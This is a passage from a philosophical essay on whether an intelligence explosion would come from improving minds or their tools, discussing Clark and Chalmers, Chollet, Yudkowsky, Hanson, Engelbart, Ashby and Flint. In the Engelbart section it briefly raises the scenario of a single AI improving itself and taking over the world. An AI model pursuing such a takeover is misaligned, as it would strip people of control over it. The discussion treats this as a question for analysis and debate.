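A critic can use these ideas to argue that some improvements to tools are improvements to the optimizer. An optimizer is whatever does the searching and choosing. If the parity principle is right, whether a step belongs to the search doesn't depend on where it happens. People do carry out some of these steps outside their heads. A Scrabble player shuffles the tiles on her tray to help her think of words, and Clark and Chalmers count the shuffling as part of her thought. Anything that improves such a step therefore improves the optimizer.

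The hippocampus, which helps to store memories, doesn't choose what to try next on its own, but a better one would surely make a better thinker. So the fact that a tool doesn't choose either is not enough to exclude it from the mind. Yudkowsky's example of rewriting the thinker was an AI that replaces its memory algorithm X with X+1. If Otto's notebook is his memory, he makes the same kind of change when he exchanges it for one with an index. He can do this in an afternoon, although a psychologist can't install a better memory algorithm in her brain, and he can use the improvement on every later problem.

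Yudkowsky could answer that the index changes how fast Otto finds a fact but not how he connects or judges facts. That is true, and it makes Otto's upgrade shallow. But an AI that improved only its memory would also leave its judgment unchanged, so Otto's upgrade doesn't belong in a different category. The remaining difference is one of degree, and it depends on how much of the search the outside part carries out.

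The researcher with the searchable notebook is a stronger case than Otto. She decides which experiment to run partly by seeing which ones have already failed. If last spring's failures were hard to find in the old notebook and are easy to find in the new one, she will choose differently, because the set of designs she seriously considers has changed.

### Coupled to a mind, or part of one

The philosophers Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa think that arguments for the extended mind often rest on a fallacy. In *The Bounds of Cognition* (2008), they argue that a process can depend closely on its surroundings without spreading into them. The metal strip in a thermostat bends as the temperature of the room changes, but the bending doesn't extend into the room. They have also joked that, by this reasoning, a pencil thinks that two and two make four because it is coupled to a mathematician. They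 propose that thinking involves states that have meaning in their own right, whereas the ink in Otto's notebook has meaning only because people agree on how to read it.

Clark replied that a single neuron doesn't think that two and two make four either. The question is whether the pencil is part of a larger system that thinks, not whether it thinks by itself. He also pointed out that people can reason by picturing overlapping circles that stand for groups of things, which is clearly thinking even though the circles get their meaning by convention. Adams and Aizawa can answer that the person picturing the circles also has many states with meaning of their own. But so does Otto, and under a rule that requires only some such states in the system, his notebook could count as part of his mind.

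Adams and Aizawa are right that coupling isn't enough, but Clark and Chalmers also require the notebook to do for Otto what memory does for Inga. The dispute is then about how alike the notebook and memory have to be. The philosopher Robert Rupert raised a stronger objection on this point in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition* (2004). People remember word pairs better when they come up with their own link between the words, and once they have learned one partner for a word, they find it harder to learn a new one. Otto's notebook shows neither effect. A psychology that treated notebooks and brains as one kind of thing would therefore lose most of its findings about memory.

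Rupert prefers the view that thinking is embedded, meaning that people constantly rely on notebooks and instruments but the mind stays in the organism. According to *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms*, this view differs from the extended view only in rejecting the claim that some of what people traditionally called the environment is literally part of the mind. Rupert adds that the organism persists while its tools come and go, and that psychologists want to explain the abilities it carries from one task to the next.

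Clark and Chalmers had anticipated part of this. They describe an opponent who believes in a "Naked Mind", a package of abilities that a person can bring to any task in any surroundings. They grant that there is something to the idea, but answer that reliability is what matters. An engineer who always wears a slide rule on his belt can count on it, and brains also fail people who are asleep or drunk. As for the memory experiments, Clark thought Rupert was asking for too close a match, since a Martian whose memory lacked these quirks would still have a memory. Some later defenders gave up on close matches. *Enacting Media* describes this "second wave", which draws on another of Clark's ideas, that outside structures are valuable because they complement what brains do. Otto's notebook, for example, helps him because it doesn't forget as people do.

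Rupert probably has the better case about what psychologists should study. That matters less for the explosion argument, because he and Clark agree on the facts that bear on it. Both accept that a better notebook leads to better searching, and they disagree only about whether the improved thing is the mind. A critic of Good could concede that tools aren't part of the mind and still maintain that the gains come from people and equipment working together. But Rupert does give Good's defenders a respectable account of the protected level. If the same organism goes from a slide rule to a laptop with its abilities intact, something real stayed fixed while the tools improved, regardless of how we choose to describe it.

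### What stays outside

Clark and Chalmers extend the mind to include some tools, but not all. A particle accelerator meets none of their conditions. Physicists don't consult it whenever they have to act, its results take long analysis, and they check those results against other experiments before believing them. It also fails the parity principle, since nobody would call proton collisions thinking if they happened inside someone's head. It is less clear whether the AI model that writes a researcher's code counts as part of the researcher's mind.

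| Condition | Otto's notebook | The researcher's AI model | A particle accelerator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant use | Yes | Yes, for most of her code | No |
| Easy access | Yes | Yes | No |
| Automatic trust | Yes | Only if she skips the tests | No |
| Past endorsement | Yes | No, the code is new | No |

The model does far more searching than any notebook, yet it meets fewer of the four conditions, because Clark and Chalmers wrote them for beliefs, which a person stores and later retrieves. For a process such as rotating a shape, they require only that the outside part be reliably available and do something that would count as thinking if it happened in the head. A model that compares six ways of loading data easily meets that standard. The four conditions are therefore a poor guide to what belongs to an optimizer, although the parity principle may be a decent one.

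The boundary is also blurred. Clark and Chalmers say that the notion of belief gradually stops applying as cases lose the features of Otto's, and that the answer for cases in between may be indeterminate or may depend on the standards used. They rightly insist that this doesn't cast doubt on the central cases, but it does mean that two well-informed observers could disagree about whether a particular upgrade improved the thinker.

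A more serious problem for the critic is that even if we knew exactly where minds end, we still wouldn't know which improvements lead to more improvements. Otto's index may be part of his mind, but it doesn't help anyone make better notebooks. The next generation of AI models depends on chip factories, which aren't part of anyone's mind.

### Chalmers on both sides

A footnote in "The Extended Mind" (1998) explains that its authors are listed in order of how strongly they believed its central thesis, with Clark first. Chalmers still believed the thesis enough to sign the paper, and twelve years later he defended the idea of an intelligence explosion. The two views are compatible, and he saw no conflict between them.

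Chalmers divides the argument for an intelligence explosion into three claims: there will be AI as intelligent as an average human, then AI+, which is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and then AI++, which is at least as far beyond that human as that human is beyond a mouse. The step from AI to AI+ depends on an *extendible method*, a way of producing intelligence that people can easily improve to yield more intelligent systems. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but it isn't obviously extendible, because getting better at conceiving children doesn't make them more intelligent. Copying a brain in software isn't obviously extendible either, since beyond a certain point a better copy is only more faithful. Programming, machine learning and artificial evolution probably are extendible, because people can nearly always improve a program or a learning algorithm.

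The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that no method is extendible without limit. Chalmers replied that he needs only a small extension, enough to get from AI to AI+. After that, his argument relies on the proportionality thesis, and he expects more intelligent systems to find new methods. Whoever extends the method at the first step is improving a technique for making minds, which is what a toolmaker does. So, although Chalmers doesn't draw this conclusion, his argument doesn't need the distinction between thinker and tool until machines take over the designing.

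Chalmers lists the extended mind among the routes to AI+. Besides drugs, genes, surgery and schooling, he mentions placing the brain in "an ever more sophisticated environment". He measures AI+ against present human standards and stipulates that minds extended by technology count as artificial, so a person with good enough tools could be an AI+. Such a person might find further enhancements, which could start an intelligence explosion. But Chalmers expects this to be a first stage at best, because a system with a biological core is limited by the core's slow processing and perhaps by its architecture.

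Chalmers has the same worry about an argument that a teacher put to him at a discussion in Berkeley. If people could train a superteacher, better than any existing teacher at every kind of teaching, she could train still better teachers, and a teaching explosion would follow. He doubts that any simple extension of teacher training would produce the first superteacher, and he suspects that the brain's limited capacity would bring diminishing returns. The parody has the same form as Good's argument, but no one knows of an extendible method that would start the explosion.

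Chalmers also gives a version of the argument that doesn't refer to intelligence and applies wherever the boundary of the system is drawn. Let G be some ability, such as programming, and let G′(x) be the highest level of G in any system that x can create, where x could be a brain, a brain with a notebook or a whole laboratory. G is self-amplifying if G′(x) is higher than G(x) and if, along the line of successors, whenever G increases by some factor, G′ increases by at least that factor. If programming ability is self-amplifying and a laboratory can create a system 1.1 times as good at programming as itself, 49 generations are enough for a hundredfold gain.

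The boundary between a mind and its tools does have to stay the same from one generation to the next, and extended cognition then creates a problem for Good's argument. He compared his machine with "any man however clever", but its real rival at designing machines is a clever man with computers, colleagues and a library. Suppose, with invented numbers, that these raise a person's design ability from 1 to 100. A machine with an ability of 2 is twice as good as the unaided person and far worse than the aided one. With the same equipment, the machine might reach 200, or only 105 if the result depends mostly on the equipment. Good's induction can still begin at 105, but with a much smaller margin than his comparison of minds suggests.

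Chalmers gave a partial answer in reply to two critics, the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen, who had stressed the role of the body in intelligence, and the psychiatrist Chris Nunn, who had stressed the role of culture. If bodies and surroundings are crucial to intelligence, Chalmers argues, builders can give the AI a robot body and the company of other intelligent systems, or simulate its environment along with its brain. He admits that this simulation could take more resources than simulating a brain alone. His answer shows that extended minds are no barrier to building AI, but it also means that builders must create, and then improve, a considerably larger system.

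### Minds extended by generative AI

In *Extending Minds with Generative AI*, Clark (2025) argues that people have always built hybrid thinking systems out of brains and outside resources, and that working with AI continues the habit. Fears that a new technology will weaken the mind go back at least to Plato, who worried about writing. As a more hopeful example, Clark points to the board game Go, where human players' moves became more original after programs surpassed them. Here, better programs improved the players' own thinking, and the players keep what they learned when they play without the programs.

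Clark also wants people to become better at judging what to trust and when. This is sensible advice, but it is in some tension with the 1998 paper, which counted automatic trust among the things that made Otto's notebook part of his mind. The more carefully a researcher checks the code her model writes, the less the model resembles the notebook. Clark could reply that people also learn to doubt their own hunches, and that checking a hunch doesn't make it any less theirs.

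Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, think that generative AI needs its own category. They call it "midtended" cognition because it falls between creation that a person intends and steers from within, and processes that extend outside her. For example, a programmer types half a function and accepts the model's ending, which she neither thought of nor looked up. If such endings shape what she tries next, the model does some of the choosing that was supposed to separate an optimizer from its tools.

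An article on Discover magazine's website combined Clark's extended mind with Chalmers's discussion of enhancement and proposed that the singularity would be a gradual process in which machines augment human minds. Its evidence was Advanced Chess, in which players consult computers during the game. A person with a computer used to beat either one alone, but chess programs are now so strong that a human partner adds little, if anything.

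If Otto dies, his notebook no longer guides anyone. But a chess program keeps finding good moves without its human partner, and a model that can propose and test its own designs might keep improving them without the researcher. Tyler expected this change. Even if Clark and Chalmers are right about every partnership between people and machines so far, how fast machines could improve on their own would still be an open question.

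## The case that civilization has always improved itself

Some critics of the explosion argument appeal to history and take no position on where a mind ends. They argue that civilization shows how a self-improving system behaves. The best-known statement of this view is the 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* by François Chollet, who created Keras, a software library for building neural networks. Yudkowsky quoted much of the essay in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he worked.

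### Brains as parts of a larger system

Chollet argues against the idea that a first "seed AI", slightly better than people at solving problems in general, would set off an intelligence explosion. He objects to treating intelligence as a property of the brain that can be increased on its own. In his view, a brain works only together with a body, an upbringing and a culture. Children who grow up in the wild don't develop human intelligence, and a gifted person born 10,000 years ago would never have learned to read. He compares improving the brain alone to speeding up a factory's conveyor belt and expecting the whole factory to produce more.

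Chollet then argues that no individual could build the first superhuman AI, and that civilization will do it over a very long time, with more of the thinking stored in books, computers and mathematics than in anyone's head. He infers that a superhuman AI won't be able to design an AI greater than itself, "no more than any of us can". It will contribute to civilization, and civilization will build the next one. On this account, human problem-solving has been improving itself all along, because most of it resides in shared tools. "The recursive loop has been in action for a long time," Chollet writes, and he expects better brains to change it no more than earlier aids to intelligence did.

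Chollet also argues that such loops meet resistance. Manufacturing robots help to make better manufacturing robots, a large empire has more soldiers to conquer new land, and an investor with more money can earn more. But he holds that the parts of a system that don't improve become bottlenecks, and that opposing forces arise. In science, for example, more knowledge means longer training and narrower specialties. He thinks physicists achieved about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950, although the later ones had far more knowledge to build on. He concludes that civilization's loop advances "at a roughly linear pace", meaning by about the same amount in each period.

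### Intel's chips and Vinding's tools

In 2010 the software engineer Ramez Naam had made a similar argument about a single company, in a passage that the philosopher Magnus Vinding quotes in *When Machines Improve Machines*. Naam claims that groups of people working together with software and enormous stores of knowledge are already superhuman intelligences. One of them is Intel, whose engineers design microprocessors on computers that run on microprocessors. Faster chips allow more sophisticated simulations and let the design software take over more of the work, which helps the engineers make the next chips faster. Yet Intel didn't take off, and Naam reports that Intel, Google and most other large technology companies grow more slowly, in percentage terms, as they get bigger.

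Intel is a good example of a loop, but company growth is a poor measure of the loop's strength because revenue depends on customers and rivals as well as engineers. Sales could stay flat in a year when a company's chips became much faster. A better measure would be how much a faster chip shortens the design of the next one. Yudkowsky guessed that computers from ten years in the future would have saved Intel only one month in 18. Those computers would have been about a hundred times as fast, so his guess implies a very weak loop. The loop could have grown stronger over time, however. Tim Tyler, in his comments at Overcoming Bias, attributed decades of steady progress in chips to a "self-improving computer industry" and added that computers do more of the design in each generation.

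Vinding goes further and argues that cognitive abilities are themselves tools. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon had argued that an AI able to redesign itself "improves the intelligence that does the improving". Vinding answers that the newest tools have always helped to build the next ones. "I think it's tools all the way down," he writes. RNA is a tool that built another tool, DNA, which built brains, which are also tools. He compares intelligence to a country's economic output, an informative number that sums up countless separate things, and nobody worries that a country's output will suddenly explode when it reaches a certain level.

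Vinding uses the word "tool" for anything that helps to achieve a goal, so his argument doesn't remove the distinction between optimizers and tools. A drill and a chess program are both tools by this definition, but only the chess program compares possible moves and picks one. Improving tools that search might still have a different effect from improving tools that don't.

His argument about bottlenecks doesn't depend on what he calls a tool. He doubts that human programmers are the main limit on building better machines. Even if they were, a million times as many programmers would soon run short of something else, such as hardware or energy, and the whole economy works to relieve those shortages. So he thinks that asking whether intelligence can explode is basically asking whether the economy can. He grants that the world economy's growth rate has risen rapidly in the past, but he doubts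 that it will again because of recent trends in economic growth and computer hardware.

### Explosions made of many minds

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, three researchers on a Google team, accept most of this history and still expect an intelligence explosion. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026), they argue that earlier explosions came from new ways of combining minds, while individual brains stayed much as they were. Primates became more intelligent as their groups grew larger. Language let each generation build on what earlier ones had learned, and writing, law and bureaucracy stored social intelligence in institutions. A Sumerian scribe who kept the grain accounts didn't understand what the accounting system did for the economy, so the system was in a practical sense more intelligent than he was. Hutchins observed much the same thing about the navigation team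 he studied.

They expect the next explosion to have the same form, with billions of people working alongside even more AI agents, and they compare its growth to that of a city. Part of their evidence comes from inside single AI models. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B are reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. In an earlier study, Evans, Agüera y Arcas and others found that these chains read like debates, with questions and corrections from different points of view. They artificially increased this behavior to test its effect, and concluded that it explains why the models do better on hard problems. The behavior grew when developers rewarded the models only for correct answers, without training them to debate.

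This is a reasonable account of what intelligence consists of, but Evans and colleagues give no growth rates. By an explosion they mean the appearance of a new kind of collective, which might take a decade or ten thousand years. Their argument also gives less reason than it seems to for expecting the gains to spread. The company that trained a self-debating model can keep it on its own servers, and could run a million copies of it as a large society. An explosion made of many minds could therefore take place inside one project.

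### Engelbart's tools for making tools

Douglas Engelbart, best known for inventing the computer mouse, tried to start such a loop on purpose. His 1962 report for the Stanford Research Institute, *Augmenting Human Intellect*, defines his aim as "increasing the capability of a man to approach a complex problem situation" and to solve it (quoted in Nielsen's 2015 slides on the report). He wanted to improve a whole system rather than devise "isolated clever tricks". Thirty-six years before the example of Otto and his notebook, he counted language, artifacts, methodology and training as parts of that system along with the human being, so a new screen, a better notation and a course in using them would all improve it.

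Engelbart's team worked on tools that would help it build better tools. In 1968 he demonstrated the results to about 1,000 computer professionals in San Francisco. The public saw a computer mouse for the first time, along with hypertext, email and videoconferencing.

Hanson made Engelbart a test case in the 2008 debate. Hanson had imagined a company called UberTool that would repeatedly use its tools to improve its tools, until it could more or less "take over the world". In a post at Overcoming Bias, he called Engelbart the person who had come closest to carrying out such a plan. Hanson acknowledged that Engelbart had never claimed his team might take over the world. But Engelbart had recognized the possibilities of the most powerful invention of his century before almost anyone else, he knew in detail what the tools would look like, and he led a skilled team for years. Hanson asked what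 odds of a takeover would have been reasonable.

The team didn't come close. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up, and Hanson saw no sign that its tools had made it radically productive, even at improving those tools. In *Friendly Teams*, a follow-up post at Overcoming Bias, he doubted that it would have helped much if Engelbart had traveled forward in time to see modern software, because good tools depend on thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. He then asked what makes it reasonable to fear that a small team of AIs, or a single AI, would improve itself and take over, "if the UberTool scenario is not."

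Hanson accepted that growth can speed up. He believed that humans displaced chimpanzees, farmers displaced hunters, and industry displaced farming, each time because one group had a head start on a faster way of growing. But he doubted that these speedups were local, as he doubted that an AI speedup would be.

One of his readers objected at Overcoming Bias that Engelbart "PRETTY MUCH DID" build the UberTool, since today's computers and networks augment human thought as he had planned, and nobody could design the next generation of chips without the current one. The reader seems right that computers help us design better computers, but this loop succeeded only on the scale of the whole industry, long after Engelbart's team had dispersed.

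### Why the mouse wasn't enough

Yudkowsky replied in the post "Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive" that Engelbart had underestimated how much mental work happens out of sight, a common mistake in the AI of his time. Cutting and pasting text is much easier than retyping it, but the hard part of writing is thinking of good sentences, and a word processor doesn't help with that. Suppose Engelbart overestimated tenfold how much of a writer's effort went into dealing with the typewriter. A tool he expected to make writers 20 percent more productive would then make them only 2 percent more productive.

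Engelbart also imagined users as capable as himself. Yudkowsky thought that no software could turn an average user into an Engelbart. He cited the Windows Vista shutdown menu, a small feature that was still unimpressive after 43 people at Microsoft had some input on it for more than a year.

Hanson doubted that modern tools had made office workers only 10 percent more productive than in 1950. Yudkowsky replied that he cared about "reinvestable improvement", the part of a gain that goes into making better tools. By that standard, even a large gain in office work counts for little. Some programmers still preferred Emacs, a text editor that works without a mouse, and he doubted that computer science would be far behind without the mouse. He thought the mouse would have mattered much more if every click had raised its user's IQ by one point.

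Yudkowsky then argued that a team improving its own tools can't outpace a world with a thousand times as many brains. If a tool raises the team's productivity by 50 percent, and this leads to further gains of 10 percent and then 1 percent, the team ends up only about 67 percent more productive. The team also gets most of its progress from other people. If it creates only 1 percent of the progress it uses, making its own work 50 percent more productive speeds up the total by half a percent. Engelbart would have had to buy chips from Intel and electricity from a utility company, and he couldn't improve either. Yudkowsky concluded that a concentrated explosion has to "swallow as much as possible" of the processes that drive it.

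All these percentages are Yudkowsky's guesses, and the Engelbart case can't settle his disagreement with Hanson, because neither would have expected a small team with better tools to take over the world. They disagree about whether an AI would be different. A reader at Overcoming Bias argued that it would be. The mouse made later software easier to write, but it could not write Windows XP by itself. That also took factories, money, skilled labor and some genius. The reader's point was that each step in computing is necessary but not sufficient for the next, whereas a self-improving AI would be both.

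"Sufficient" is too strong a word, because an AI also needs chips and electricity, and at first it would have to get them from the same suppliers as Engelbart. Yudkowsky made a similar point about tiny self-copying machines, which might make 25, 50 or 99 percent of their own parts and still need one expensive chip from outside. An AI might likewise do half of the work of designing its successor, or nearly all. In the case of the 50 percent gain, doing half of the work would speed up the total by 25 percent instead of half a percent.

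Yudkowsky's answer therefore depends on both how deeply a tool affects thinking and how much of the work happens inside one project. The second factor is close to what Chollet would say, since it makes the speed of improvement depend on the whole system that produces it. Yudkowsky and Chollet disagree about whether an AI could ever absorb enough of that system.

### Yudkowsky's reply to Chollet

Yudkowsky replies to the essay passage by passage. To the complaint that believers in an explosion think only of individual minds, he answers that the number of agents hardly matters, because a hundred agents that pursue goals coherently might as well be one when seen from outside. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a collective must be harmless or slow, and it applies to Evans and colleagues too. But it assumes that the agents work together well, which Chollet doubts and which may get harder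 as their number grows.

Yudkowsky also tries to show that one capable mind can beat many. He describes a game in which the chess champion Garry Kasparov defeated thousands of players who coordinated their moves online with help from four chess masters. He also cites AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go only by playing against itself and surpassed all human knowledge of the game in three days. He uses these cases against an assumption he finds in Chollet, that no single agent can get much further on a problem than a whole civilization has.

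The assumption is false as a general rule, and Yudkowsky is right that anyone who wants to apply it to AI design has to show why that problem is special. There are possible reasons to think it is. Kasparov had learned from centuries of human chess, so his victory doesn't show that a mind can do without civilization. AlphaGo Zero had a complete simulation of its world because Go is fully defined by its rules, whereas an AI designer has to run experiments to find out how well a design works.

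Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, makes a related argument about current systems. Reed thinks a system can get good at solving problems only by encountering them, through slow and expensive work in the real world, whereas many people expect superintelligence soon after AI takes over AI research. Yudkowsky had already responded to arguments of this kind in 2017. He argued that showing a mind needs some experience doesn't show that it needs a great deal, and that an AI might learn in three days what takes a person thirty years. His logic is correct, but neither he nor Reed estimates how much experience an AI would need.

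Chollet's argument from gifted people is weaker. He says that if intelligence were decisive, people with exceptionally high IQs would take over the world. Yudkowsky replies that human brains differ very little from one another compared with the range of possible minds. The failure of the cleverest chimpanzees to build rockets doesn't show that people can't reach the Moon.

He is also persuasive about speed. He agrees that the world is full of self-improvement if the term covers any process with a positive feedback loop. But the chain reaction in a nuclear weapon is also such a loop, and it runs far faster than anyone can think. Using one name for robots, empires and bombs obscures the practical question of how fast each loop runs. Chollet allows that such systems may improve along an S-shaped curve, which rises steeply before it levels off. The energy of a bomb follows such a curve, and an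 AI could too and still end up far beyond human ability.

None of this shows that the loop through AI would be fast. Feedback can produce an explosion, as it does in the bomb, but Chollet's examples show that it doesn't always. So the disagreement is about what limits the loop. Chollet writes that human brains "were never a significant bottleneck" in designing AI. Yudkowsky calls this startling, and guesses that researchers who thought a thousand times as fast might speed up progress fiftyfold. Yudkowsky's argument is stronger here, because Chollet would need to show that faster thinking would make almost no difference.

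Chollet adds that improvement slows down because smarter parts have more trouble coordinating. Yudkowsky responds that the same problem would have kept people from becoming much more intelligent than chimpanzees. He takes the growth of hominid brains over the past few million years as evidence that extra brain size became more and more useful as the brain's organization improved. He calls this evidence complicated, though, and it doesn't apply directly to laboratories or crowds of AI agents.

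### Straight lines and doublings

Chollet and Yudkowsky disagree most sharply over the historical record. Chollet says civilization's progress has been linear, and that recursively self-improving systems "cannot achieve exponential progress in practice". Yudkowsky thinks a graph of world output on almost any timescale refutes this.

For output he is clearly right. If world output had risen by the same amount every year for the past 10,000 years, from almost nothing, the people of 5,000 years ago, when writing was new, would have produced half as much as the world does now. They produced far less. Output also depends on many inputs, and as Yudkowsky puts it, the world economy didn't run out of wheat in 1200. Its growth shows that people keep finding ways around bottlenecks.

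But Chollet's best evidence concerns scientific discovery, and Yudkowsky agrees "broadly" that recent progress in science has been about linear. Science can progress linearly while economic output grows exponentially. Suppose that scientists and engineers make one important advance every year, and that each advance raises world output by 2 percent. The number of advances, which supports Chollet's view, then grows linearly, while output, which supports Yudkowsky's, doubles about every 35 years.

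Neither pattern amounts to an intelligence explosion. Output that doubles every 35 years grows at a constant percentage rate, so steady exponential growth refutes Chollet's claim without supporting Good's. The linear scientific progress Chollet describes doesn't show what would happen if scientists themselves improved, because their brains were much the same in 1950 as in 1900.

Yudkowsky and Chollet also explain the slow pace of science differently. Chollet attributes it to limits that any such system meets, including the growing burden of learning what others have already found out. Yudkowsky blames bureaucracies "shooting themselves in the foot", and expects a single unified agent to avoid the problem. He adds that people have to start learning from scratch, whereas software can copy what it knows. The point about copying is strong, because programs can already do this. His claim about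 bureaucracy is weaker, because a large AI project may consist of many agents that have to divide up their work and check one another's results, and he offers no evidence that they would avoid the problems of human organizations.

Chollet's argument fits the longest stretch of history least well, because growth hasn't kept a steady pace. Hanson describes the arrival of farming and of industry as shifts to faster modes of growth, and Vinding accepts that the growth rate has jumped before. Farming also fed a larger population, which could produce more ideas. Hanson stresses that such jumps are very rare. But both happened within the self-improving civilization that Chollet describes, so its long history doesn't guarantee that better brains would leave its pace unchanged.

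## Whether the boundary of a system is arbitrary

Chollet and Yudkowsky could agree on all the historical growth figures and still disagree about whether a thinker was improving or only its tools were. If the answer depends only on where one chooses to draw the line between them, much of their dispute is about words. The formal arguments that a system's boundary is a matter of choice began in cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in animals and machines, which took shape in the 1940s.

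### Why no machine reorganizes itself

The British psychiatrist and cybernetics pioneer W. Ross Ashby wanted to know what it could mean for a machine to change its own organization. In *Principles of the Self-Organizing Dynamic System* (1947), he described how a fully predictable machine could seem to do so. In *Principles of the self-organizing system* (1962), he concluded that, strictly speaking, no machine can.

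The statistician Cosma Shalizi summarizes the reasoning in *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*, an entry in his online notebooks. Ashby used "organization" to mean the rule that takes each present state of a machine to the next one, so a machine that reorganized itself would have to change this rule. A robot vacuum cleaner that stops cleaning to look for its charger when its battery runs low is still following one rule, "clean unless the battery is low, and then go and charge". If its owner presses a button that makes it mop instead, the rule does change, but the owner changed it. Counting the owner as part of the machine gives a larger machine that again has one fixed rule.

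Ashby accepted that a system's separate parts can join up by themselves, but he denied that a machine could change itself from a bad way of behaving to a good one. *More on self-organisation varieties* (Berrisford, 2017) quotes his argument that a machine S can only appear to do this when it is coupled to another machine x, and then "the part S can be self-organizing within the whole S+x". Jeffrey Goldstein's introduction to a reprint of Ashby's 1962 paper explains that Ashby's homeostat worked this way. It kept a few essential variables within safe limits. If a change in its surroundings pushed them outside those limits, a higher level of the machine, which nothing reorganized in turn, reset the lower level's connections at random, and the homeostat survived if the new connections happened to work.

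If Ashby is right, every system has a protected level, even an AI that rewrites all its own code, so having one doesn't distinguish such an AI from humanity. Shalizi doubts, however, that Ashby's sense of "self-organization" is what most people mean by the word. The explosion argument also doesn't need a system that changes its most basic rule. Yudkowsky's answer about machine code and the laws of physics applies here too, since a fixed base doesn't weaken his case if it doesn't choose among designs. Ashby's argument therefore doesn't refute Good's prediction, but it undermines the word "self", because whether S improved itself or x improved S depends on whether x counts as part of S.

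In his 1952 book *Design for a Brain*, Ashby called the line between a creature and its surroundings "partly conceptual, and to that extent arbitrary". He granted that anatomy gives a unique and obvious boundary, but thought that the boundary becomes vague when one asks how the whole thing works. When a mechanic with an artificial arm repairs an engine, the arm can count as part of the man or as part of the machinery he is struggling with. A sculptor's chisel, and even the bones in his arm, can count as part of what shapes the marble or as part of what his nervous system has to control. A child has to learn to chew bread without biting her tongue, so for her brain the tongue is as much a part of the environment as the bread.

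### Programs that are also data

Computers make the boundary even harder to draw because they usually store programs in the same memory as data. A letter and the word processor that opens it are both stored as numbers, and a program can edit either.

Yudkowsky's example of an AI that replaces its memory algorithm X with a better one, X+1, therefore has two correct descriptions. If the system is the program, it rewrote part of itself, but if the system is the processor, it kept the same instruction set and only changed some numbers in memory. Berrisford similarly asks whether a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, could change its own predefined rules. A universal Turing machine never changes its basic table of rules, but it reads its program from a tape that it can overwrite, so it can change almost everything about what it does afterwards.

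Whether a memory can be changed is a physical fact, about brains as much as about chips, and it stays the same however we describe the system. If the engineers had burned X into a read-only chip, the AI could have discovered X+1 and still been unable to use it. Yudkowsky's argument depends on whether the AI can change its code, not on whether that code is "really" a thinker or only data.

### Optimizing without an optimizer

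The AI researcher Alex Flint proposes doing without the optimizer in his 2020 essay *The ground of optimization*. He defines an *optimizing system* as a physical system that tends to move from a wide range of starting states to a small set of target states, despite disturbances. The system includes both whatever does the optimizing and whatever it works on.

One of his examples is a computer program that finds the square root of two by starting with a guess and repeatedly correcting it. If someone overwrites the current guess, the program still reaches the same answer. Most programs would crash or give a wrong result after such a change. Similarly, a team of builders sealed in a chamber with materials and a blueprint will probably produce the house in the blueprint even if someone knocks down a wall. Billiard balls in motion are not an optimizing system, because moving one ball changes where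 they all come to rest.

Flint uses a tree to argue that optimization doesn't need an optimizer. A tree keeps growing toward its full size after losing a branch, and may sprout again from the stump if someone cuts it down. He doesn't treat its DNA as the part in charge, because DNA does nothing without the rest of the cell, and every cell has a copy. Similarly, someone trying to make money needs a liver, but Flint thinks it's a mistake to ask whether the liver is an optimizer, like asking whether a planet or its star is "doing the orbiting".

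This seems to support the critics, since a laboratory may be more like the tree than like a thinker with tools. But Flint also measures how far a system divides into a part that optimizes and a part that is optimized, which he calls its *duality*. A robot moving a vase has high duality because it can recover if someone moves the vase, but a tiny change to its code can stop it altogether. A tree has low duality. One can measure duality by disturbing each part and watching what happens, so for Flint some systems do have a line between optimizer and object that can be found by experiment.

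In a comment on the essay, a reviewer objected that Flint's definition omits learning. The reviewer argued that an agent can steer many different worlds toward a goal without knowing in advance which one it is in. Without that condition, the definition also covers bacteria spreading an infection and runaway global warming, which are dangerous in very different ways from AI. The objection is a good one, especially for self-improvement, because Flint's definition describes where a system ends up and how reliably it gets there, but not whether it gets better at getting there. The root-finding program meets the definition even though it will never find roots any faster. The undated research page *Defining optimization* notes that people tend to feel they know an optimizing system when they see one, but that there is still no accepted formal definition.

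Giving up the sharp line helps both sides of the argument. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant contrast two imaginary agents, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei stands outside his world and affects it only by sending out actions, as in computer scientist Marcus Hutter's standard mathematical model of a perfect agent. Emmy is part of her world and made of the same material. Flint explains that it is hard to design an agent like Alexei that can improve its own thinking, because its thinking isn't among the things it can act on. Only an agent like Emmy could do what Yudkowsky's AI does, so the kind of explosion he describes requires a thinker with no sharp boundary around it.

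### What stays the same in every frame

Flint writes about optimization, and Abel, Barreto and colleagues make a related argument about agency, a system's capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal, in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025). They borrow a philosophical account in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal and adapts its behavior to pursue that goal. They argue that whether a system has each property depends on choices an observer makes beforehand, which they call a *reference frame*.

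They illustrate the choice of boundary with the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which can count as part of the person or not. Their example from AI is a program that processes what it observes with a neural network, which consists of many layers of calculation. The program's boundary can be drawn around the whole network or only around its last few layers. If it is drawn around the last few, engineers who improve the early layers are improving the agent's environment rather than the agent. The choice also affects other important things, such as which course of action is best for the agent.

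A system's goal depends on the frame because any behavior fits some goal. Even a broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees can count as having the goal of keeping the room at 20 degrees. Whether a system adapts depends on which changes count. A program with a fixed response to each input is adaptive if any change in its output counts, but not if its rule has to change. The vacuum cleaner's rule did not change, so it does not meet the second standard.

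Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, but admit that they haven't defined reference frames mathematically or proved their main claim. They also leave open how to choose a frame, though they mention one possibility from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who thought we should treat something as an agent when doing so is useful. If usefulness means predicting what happens, the choice is less arbitrary than it sounds, because some frames predict better than others.

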